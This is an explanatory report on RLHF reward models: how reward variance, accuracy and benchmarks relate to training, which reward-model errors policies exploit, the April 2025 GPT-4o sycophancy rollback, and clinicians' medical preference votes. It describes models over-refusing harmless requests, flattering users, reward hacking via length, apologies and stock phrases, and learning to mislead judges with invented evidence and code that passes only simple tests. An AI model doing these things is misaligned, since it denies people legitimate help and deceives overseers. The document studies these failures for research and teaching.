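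Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Other things being equal, the time needed to raise the average proxy or gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In the example, the second reward model's variance is 10,000 times lower, which raises the theorem's lower bound on training time by a factor of about 22, the cube root of 10,000. Training in the example takes 100 times as long.

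Razin and colleagues also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score a single good answer far above all the others, and the policy then moves towards that answer. This result is about speed, and they still consider accuracy desirable because inaccurate reward models are usually easier to hack if training continues.

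### Did the most accurate reward model give the best policy?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxies. They trained five of the proxies on comparisons between answers, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself from 0 to 100 per cent. The remaining answers came from a public dataset. They made a sixth proxy by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table gives the properties of some of the proxies, with all scores on a common scale.

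| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

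The squeezed gold reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training directly on the gold reward. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including one designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. The experiment does show that a more accurate reward model does not always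 train a policy faster.

The table also shows that a reward model's accuracy depends on whose answers it is tested on. Of the five trained proxies, the one trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

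A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most. But it was inaccurate, scoring 65.4 per cent on RewardBench, and the gold reward did not rise as much. High variance therefore speeds up learning, but the policy may learn the wrong thing. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best either, and the best one differed between policies.

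### Which ranking errors matter?

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some errors hardly affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which answers gain probability during reinforcement learning. In their simplified setting, training generally moves probability away from answers that score below the policy's average, so an incorrect score below that average usually does little harm unless the answer is really one of the best.

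Errors on very improbable answers also do little harm at first. But the guarantee from Shang and colleagues covers a fixed length of training, and the initial probability an answer must stay below for an error on it to be safe shrinks exponentially as that length grows. In a long run, an error on a rare answer can therefore become disastrous, as in the example from Gans, where a rare, overrated answer eventually took over.

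Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer 60 per cent of the time, an excellent one 1 per cent of the time and poor ones otherwise. With accurate scores, the mediocre answer is better than average, so training may first make it more common. The excellent answer's probability grows slowly because it rarely appears, and the policy can keep giving mostly the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would avoid this delay.

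Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. Across several datasets and model families, these measures usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so no accuracy measure can yet replace a training run.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale, measuring 113 reward models on a benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, and in most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The correlation between benchmark score and sampling performance was 0.87.

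The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy from the open Tulu 3 family with 17 different reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. The table groups the results by how closely each reward model matched the policy in its base model or training prompts.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
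|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 from the policy's family, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the policy's family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 results use a different set of tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the results after PPO.)

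A very low benchmark score predicted poor results in PPO. Among the nine well-matched reward models, however, a higher score made almost no difference to those results once it was above about 50. The three models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but one of them barely improved the policy in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

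Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pre-trained model, so the mismatch arose from later training alone. Malik and colleagues do not establish exactly why the mismatch matters. One likely reason for the contrast with best-of-n is that picking the best of 16 answers needs only a correct ranking of answers the original policy already gives, whereas PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are and moves the policy towards new answers. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and using it on one's own base model, instead of downloading the reward model.

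Other results also suggest that the highest-scoring reward model may not be the best choice for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores generally tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score did not necessarily produce a better policy. In its experiments, the reward model's size was a better guide. A 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length much more stable and gave better results.

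Benchmarks seem to predict a trained model's performance better when they match its intended task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models, then tested the policies' cultural knowledge. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicted results for personalised answers much better than other benchmarks. Both papers tested benchmarks of their own design on closely related tasks, so independent tests might find a smaller advantage.

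Two reward models with almost identical scores on several benchmarks can produce opposite results in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

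Lai and colleagues think the difference comes from the reward models' reasons for their choices. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. Another language model checked the reasons behind each correct choice against reference explanations. Depending on the benchmark, it judged the reasons unsound for 37 to 62 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20 to 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

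This is plausible, since a policy that learns to add bullet points will score higher with such a reward model without becoming more sympathetic. But the comparison covers only two reward models, and Qwen3-14B may have benefited from belonging to the same family as the policy. A written reason may also differ from what determined the choice.

### What should a developer measure?

The most useful accuracy test uses the policy's own answers to the prompts it will train on, judged by the people whose preferences matter. A developer should repeat the test during training, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less with each other as the policy changes. The developer can also use these answers to check reward variance. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to answers that experts consider very different, the policy will learn slowly even if the reward model ranks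 them correctly.

Other checks need few or no new labels. A developer can paraphrase the answers and count how often the ranking changes, or train a second reward model and count how often the two pick different winners. The second model should preferably have a different base model, because reward models that share pre-training also share errors. If the two disagree, either at least one is wrong or the answers are about equally good, but they can also agree and both be wrong.

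A short training run remains the best test, provided that someone other than the reward model judges the results.

None of these experiments used a small set of expert comparisons, so applying their results to one is an inference. Underspecification is probably worse with a small set, because fewer comparisons rule out fewer scoring rules. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to offset one difference between two base models, while the project with 111 physicians produced 7,034. A reward model trained only on those 7,034 would probably keep many of its base model's tendencies, but it is unclear how much a tendency such as favouring agency words would affect medical answers.

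Small test sets also make reward models hard to compare. With 300 expert-labelled test pairs and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a hospital could easily choose the worse of two reward models by chance.

A hospital choosing between two reward models could use its experts' time better by first running both on unlabelled pairs of the policy's answers. Where the models agree, an expert's label cannot show which is more accurate, because both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 20 per cent of pairs, 100 labels on those pairs are as useful for choosing between them as 500 labels on random pairs. The hospital would still need to label some random pairs to find out whether either model is good enough to use.

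## Which reward-model errors do trained models exploit?

Trained models mostly exploit reward-model errors that are easy to trigger on almost any prompt, such as overrating length, confident wording or agreement with the user. These errors can come from the human labels, from the reward model's imperfect fit to those labels, or from the optimiser's search.

A policy's answers may become too long for different reasons. Annotators may have mistaken length for thoroughness, in which case the reward model accurately reproduces their mistake. Or annotators may have wanted detail only for complicated questions, while the reward model favours long answers to every question. Or the reward model may be accurate for answers of ordinary length and wrong only about extremely long ones, which the policy rarely wrote before training made them more common.

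Lambert lists approximation error (the reward model cannot fit people's preferences), estimation error (it overfits the comparisons it was trained on) and optimisation error. Lambert calls it an open question which errors cause which failures, so the table is a judgement based on the available evidence, and most failures have more than one source.

| Failure | Most likely main source | Remedy that fits the source |
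|---|---|---|
| Excess length and formatting | Labels and reward model | Comparisons in which the shorter or plainer answer wins |
| Overconfidence | Labels and reward model | Comparisons that favour justified doubt |
| Stock phrases | Reward model, made extreme by search | New comparisons on the policy's current answers, or less optimisation |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) | Labels | Judges who know the right answer |
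| Persuasive wrong answers | Labels | Judges with more time, better tools or more expertise |
| Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | Labelling guidelines | Different guidelines |

Choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. More labels from the same annotators won't correct a mistake they all make, and stopping training early limits how far a biased reward moves the policy but doesn't remove the bias.

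### How much of the improvement is just length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group, where any gain must come from something other than length. They also ran PPO with the learned reward model replaced by a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length.

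| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Votes on a technical forum | Generated by a language model |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

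The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones. But the win rates came from language-model judges, which may also favour length. Length alone can't explain the wins, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

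Further experiments pointed to the reward model as the main source of the length bias. Tripling the KL penalty raised the share of the reward gain not explained by length on WebGPT only from 2 to 15 per cent. The researchers also balanced the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, so label imbalance cannot fully explain it.

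Length seems to explain less of the gain in newer models. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a leading reward model. Qwen's answers became 36 per cent longer and Llama's 17 per cent longer. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, Qwen's win rate rose by 9.8 percentage points and Llama's by 10.0. After a correction for length, the gains were 7.2 points for Qwen and 6.6 for Llama. On MT-Bench, which also uses a language model as judge, neither model's score changed by more than 0.1 points out of 10.

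Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model, built from DeBERTa, could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but usually preferred the correct ones once they were padded. Padding made several newer models more likely to rank a correct solution below a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

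A test can also hide a length bias if its right and wrong answers are equally long. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 study of social biases, every reward model tested preferred the longer of two scenarios in an ethics task. Each extra token raised the log-odds of a scenario being preferred by 0.07 to 0.14. Correcting for length changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, because the two scenarios had nearly the same average length. A policy in training, however, can write longer answers. If each extra token kept adding 0.1 to the log-odds, ten extra tokens would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to 73 per cent.

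Models can exploit formatting in a similar way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks for biases towards paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Part of the problem is that people can favour such styles when they vote. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that the entry was a special version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

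Voters do not always choose the longer answer, and longer or better-organised answers are sometimes more useful. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real votes in which voters preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 30 per cent longer and had at least as much formatting. These pairs can show whether a reward model has learned when length helps or only that longer answers often win.

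### Why can shorter answers become overconfident?

Removing one exploit can push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The model's stated confidence rose from an average of 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed these problems.

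This is probably because expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already score it lower. At the highest length penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, on top of any drop in the reward model's own score. Fein and colleagues measured the reward models' bias against hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five reward models gave a wrong answer a higher score without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

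Preferring direct answers to hedged ones is reasonable when the direct answer is correct, but much more harmful when it is wrong and the hedged one is correct, especially in a field such as law, where a caveat may be essential to the advice. These experiments do not show how much of the bias came from annotators and how much the reward models added.

### How can one phrase take over?

A phrase that raises the score of any answer is an especially easy exploit, because the policy doesn't need to understand the prompt to use it. Suppose that 1 per cent of the reference model's answers contain an apology, and that an apology adds 0.5 points to the score of an otherwise identical answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the weight of apologetic answers by $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$. Their share becomes

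$$\frac{0.01 \times 148}{0.01 \times 148 + 0.99} \approx 60\%$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the share of answers that contain an apology becomes 99.6 per cent. Apologising every time adds only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats of KL divergence, however long the answers are.

Huang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Optimising against it led the policy to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed. This is a single case study, so it does not show how common such collapses are. Annotators are unlikely to want an apology in every answer, so the main error was probably in what the reward model learned from their choices.

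Lambert lists other signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, including "Certainly!", "As an AI language model" and endless repetition of a single word. Developers can spot these exploits by reading a few dozen answers, because the same words appear whatever the question.

Sometimes the reward model may be right about what it measures but omit something else that matters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the policy learned to steer every text towards a wedding party. A wedding party probably is a cheerful subject, but the reward did not measure relevance to the prompt, and better sentiment labels would not have changed that.

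### Why do models agree with users who are wrong?

Sycophancy is harder to spot than a stock phrase because the user is often right. To investigate where it comes from, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

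Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favoured it 24 to 63 per cent of the time. The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 did so 31 per cent of the time, so a high benchmark score does not rule out the problem.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the reward model's internal activity that represented agreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions this way without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A simple penalty on agreement would probably have the same drawback.

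Besides the labels, the base model probably affected how strongly the reward models learned to agree with suggestions. Three of the five reward models came from the same developer and shared a training pipeline but had different base models. They favoured wrong suggestions 24, 31 and 43 per cent of the time.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In one widely reported conversation, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model praised the claim. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

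OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

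OpenAI gives no weights for these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal can reverse a ranking. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on the reward from user ratings. With the primary reward alone, the honest answer wins by 1 point. With weights of 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the user-ratings reward, the flattering answer wins by $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ points.

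Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which gave the update to a small number of users, the results suggested that people liked it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing.
- No evaluation required for release measured sycophancy.

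OpenAI gave the positive results from users more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check for sycophancy because, like the training feedback, they relied largely on what users liked in the short term. If people give flattery a thumbs-up in training data, they will probably do the same in a test. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to the update's focus on short-term feedback.

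The ratings may have recorded users' reactions accurately. The error was treating those reactions as a measure of whether an answer was good for the user, so the problem was mainly with the labels and the weight OpenAI gave them. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### Can RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

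If judges cannot tell whether an answer is correct, training can reward whatever convinces them. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and attempted programming problems from the APPS dataset. People had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right.

RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY, a reading task, and by 18.3 points on APPS, a programming task. On QuALITY, models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On APPS, they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried, and their code became harder to read.

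A reward model that predicted these judges' ratings more accurately would not solve the problem, because it would also reproduce their mistakes. The risk is probably lower than in the experiment when judges have plenty of time and good tools, but many annotators have neither. In a specialised field, annotators may also lack the knowledge to notice an error, however long they look.

RLHF does not always have this effect. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, training without a length penalty changed neither accuracy on TriviaQA nor stated confidence. The experiment included no human judgements of the answers, so it does not directly contradict Wen and colleagues, but it does suggest that the result depends on the task and the reward.

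To detect the problem, a developer needs to test judges on questions with known answers and record how often they accept wrong ones before and after training. Ordinary approval ratings cannot reveal it, because they rise as the answers become more persuasive.

### Is over-refusal really a reward-model error?

In 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Claude 2.1 refused a similar request. Many people blamed "too much RLHF", and some researchers treat excessive caution as reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, includes refusals marked "overly cautious" among its examples of hacking.

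Lambert disagrees, attributing such refusals to developers' decisions rather than the training method. Developers' guidelines for training data determine how a model balances safety and helpfulness, and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) can make the model more cautious after training. Separate safety filters may also block a request before the model sees it. Lambert adds that these refusals became less common as developers narrowed the range of harms they wanted models to avoid, which suggests that RLHF itself does not make them inevitable.

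The objection explains much of the problem, but not all of it. If developers tell annotators to prefer a refusal whenever a request might be dangerous, a model that refuses too often has learned what the developers asked for. But no sensible guideline forbids stopping a computer program, so a model that refuses to "kill" one seems to have learned to react to the word instead of the meaning of the request. Optimisation can then make the model even more cautious, as it did with the overcautious policies that Bai and colleagues trained.

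A developer can separate these causes by testing harmless requests that contain alarming words, with and without the system prompt and filters. If the refusals disappear when these are removed, the deployment settings are the cause. If they remain, the developer can ask annotators to compare a refusal with a helpful answer under the existing guidelines. If annotators prefer the refusal, the guidelines need to change. If they prefer the helpful answer but the reward model does not score it higher, the reward model is wrong. If the reward model also scores the helpful answer higher, the refusals must come from another part of training.

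## Do clinicians' preferences give a safe training signal in medicine?

Clinicians should notice many of the medical errors that ordinary annotators miss, and the evidence so far suggests that they usually prefer the safer of two answers. But the answer they prefer may still be unsafe, and they often have to choose on other grounds because the two answers seem equally safe. Their preferences are also hard to turn into a better model, because AI judges predict clinicians' choices only moderately well and a model trained on medical preference pairs can learn the style of the preferred answers instead of their medical content.

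### How safe are the models that clinicians prefer?

The largest study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians on MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians assess AI answers to medical questions. In each comparison, a clinician picked the better of two answers without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers counted −1 and −2 as failures because these ratings mean that an answer could mislead someone or is dangerous.

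The table shows Bradley-Terry scores, calculated from the votes, for some of the models. Some models also had to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
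| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model failed on harmlessness 18.0 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the next. But clinicians hardly preferred it. A gap of 0.09 between the scores means that they would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini 2.5 Flash about 52 per cent of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap. The result therefore shows that two almost equally popular models can have very different failure rates, which is a weaker claim than that clinicians favour the more dangerous one. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failure rate is about −0.06, so popularity reveals almost nothing about safety. (One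 of the paper's figures gives −0.61, which does not match the table.)

The failure rates also don't compare the models fairly, because the models answered different questions. All five models tested on ECGs had accuracy failure rates above 26 per cent, while all the others had rates below 19 per cent.

Failure rates varied widely between specialties. Clinicians found a harmlessness or accuracy failure in 89.9 per cent of ECG answers and 38.2 per cent of pathology answers, but only 3.6 per cent of reproductive health answers and 0.5 per cent of endocrinology answers. They found none in general surgery, though with only 41 answers the true rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. Some of this variation probably reflects how hard the questions were. Endocrinology questions averaged 16 words, while intensive care questions averaged 98 and more often involved several constraints.

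Differences in the mix of cases could even produce the whole gap between the top two models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on harmlessness in 31.2 per cent of pathology answers and 1.4 per cent of reproductive health answers, the study's averages for those subjects. If pathology made up 56 per cent of one model's cases and 19 per cent of the other's, and the rest were on reproductive health, their overall failure rates would be about 18 and 7 per cent. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as a test of preference scores rather than a safety ranking.

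### Do clinicians vote for the safer answer?

Individual votes are a better test, because the same clinician compared and rated the same two answers. In 46.0 per cent of the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the clinician had rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. For accuracy, the figure was 39.0 per cent. Elhassan and colleagues call these votes uninformative about safety, but in most of them the clinician had rated the two answers equally. The table separates these ties from the votes that contradicted the clinician's own ratings.

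| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Equal ratings | Chosen answer rated lower | Vote matched the ratings when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the more harmless answer 93 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The true agreement may be lower, because a clinician who likes an answer overall may rate it generously on every criterion. Ratings from a second clinician who had not seen the first clinician's choice would be stronger evidence.

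Shen and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels suggests that the few contradictory votes would do little damage in training if they were random mistakes. The ties matter more. If both answers are safe, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one, but if both are unsafe, one of them still wins. With an accuracy failure rate of 86.9 per cent on ECGs, about 76 per cent of pairs would contain two inaccurate answers, even if failures were independent. A reward model trained on those votes would learn which misreading clinicians disliked less, but not that both were misreadings, which only the separate ratings record.

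### Do surface features matter more than safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predict the votes. They used McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, defined as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the votes under the prediction model and $\ell_0$ is their log-likelihood if every vote were a coin toss. Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores 0. A score of $R^2$ means that the model gave the clinician's actual choice a probability of $2^{-(1-R^2)}$ on average (as a geometric mean), which is easier to interpret.

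| Features used | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer, or referring the case to someone else | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and concludes that they influence preference slightly more than safety does. The difference is only about 2 percentage points in the last column, and the two groups of features overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-$R^2$ by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The remaining 0.41 (approximately) is common to both, because the answers clinicians rated as safer were usually also the ones they found clearer or more complete.

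Completeness is probably not just a surface feature, because leaving something out can harm a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, and on 1,000 variations of those cases. Physicians rated how much harm could come from taking or omitting each of thousands of possible actions. Depending on the AI system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80 per cent of those errors were omissions, such as not ordering an essential test. That share may be too high, because the automated grader often treated an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Even so, a clinician who prefers the answer that includes the extra test may be choosing the safer one.

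Length is more suspect. Preferred answers in the MOOVE data were longer on average, but the analysis combined length with clarity and completeness, so it does not isolate the effect of length. Elhassan and colleagues also report harmlessness failures in 49.7 per cent of long answers and 22.6 per cent of short ones. Both figures are higher than the overall rate for any model in their main table, so the two analyses must have selected or counted ratings differently. The comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

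Two of the paper's conclusions are still sound despite these problems. A preference score cannot replace a direct measurement of how often a model fails, and an average failure rate can hide a specialty in which nearly every answer is wrong. The votes do not show that clinicians prefer dangerous answers. The researchers also did not train a model on the votes, so the paper cannot show what effect that would have. The main risk is probably that, when safety ratings are equal, a policy could earn a higher reward by writing longer or tidier answers without becoming any safer.

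### What reasons do clinicians give?

MedArena is a similar platform where clinicians ask their own questions, see answers from two randomly chosen models and vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians. Only about a third of the questions asked for the kind of factual knowledge that medical exams test. Many of the others were about treating a particular patient, explaining a condition to someone or writing clinical documents.

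Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. According to the abstract, clinicians also cited clarity more often than accuracy, but the detailed results put accuracy second. These reasons do not show that clinicians value detail more than correctness, because if both answers are correct, detail may be the main difference between them and there is no reason to mention accuracy.

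The time clinicians spent on each vote is more worrying. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, or roughly 1,400 words together. Most people would need five or six minutes to read that much, yet the median time for a vote was 55 seconds. Clinicians could start reading while the models were still writing, so they may have had somewhat longer. Many probably still skimmed, and a reader who skims can judge how detailed an answer looks but may miss a wrong dose in the middle of it. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have preferred some persuasive but incorrect answers.

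Formatting had little effect on the ranking of models. After the researchers adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.96. Length no longer significantly predicted the votes, but bold text still did. The high correlation is reassuring for anyone comparing existing models, but a policy optimised against these votes could learn to use far more bold text than any of the models in the comparison.

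### Can AI judges predict clinicians' choices?

During training, a reward model or an AI judge has to stand in for the clinicians. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models as judges on 1,026 questions about medical images. They chose difficult questions, which at most two of five small models had answered correctly. Three general practitioners compared two AI answers to each question on six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. The researchers measured how often each AI judge made the same choices as the practitioners.

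Guessing would match the practitioners about half the time. OpenAI's o1 matched their choices most often, at 68.9 per cent, followed by the open model Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3 per cent. Five models built for medicine scored between 51.3 and 57.8 per cent. With about 1,000 cases, the margin of error is roughly 3 points, so the worst of them may have been no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 52.1 per cent overall, but its scores for the 13 parts of the body average 56 per cent, so the overall figure may be a mistake.

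Medical training evidently did not make these models good judges, but most of them were also small. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

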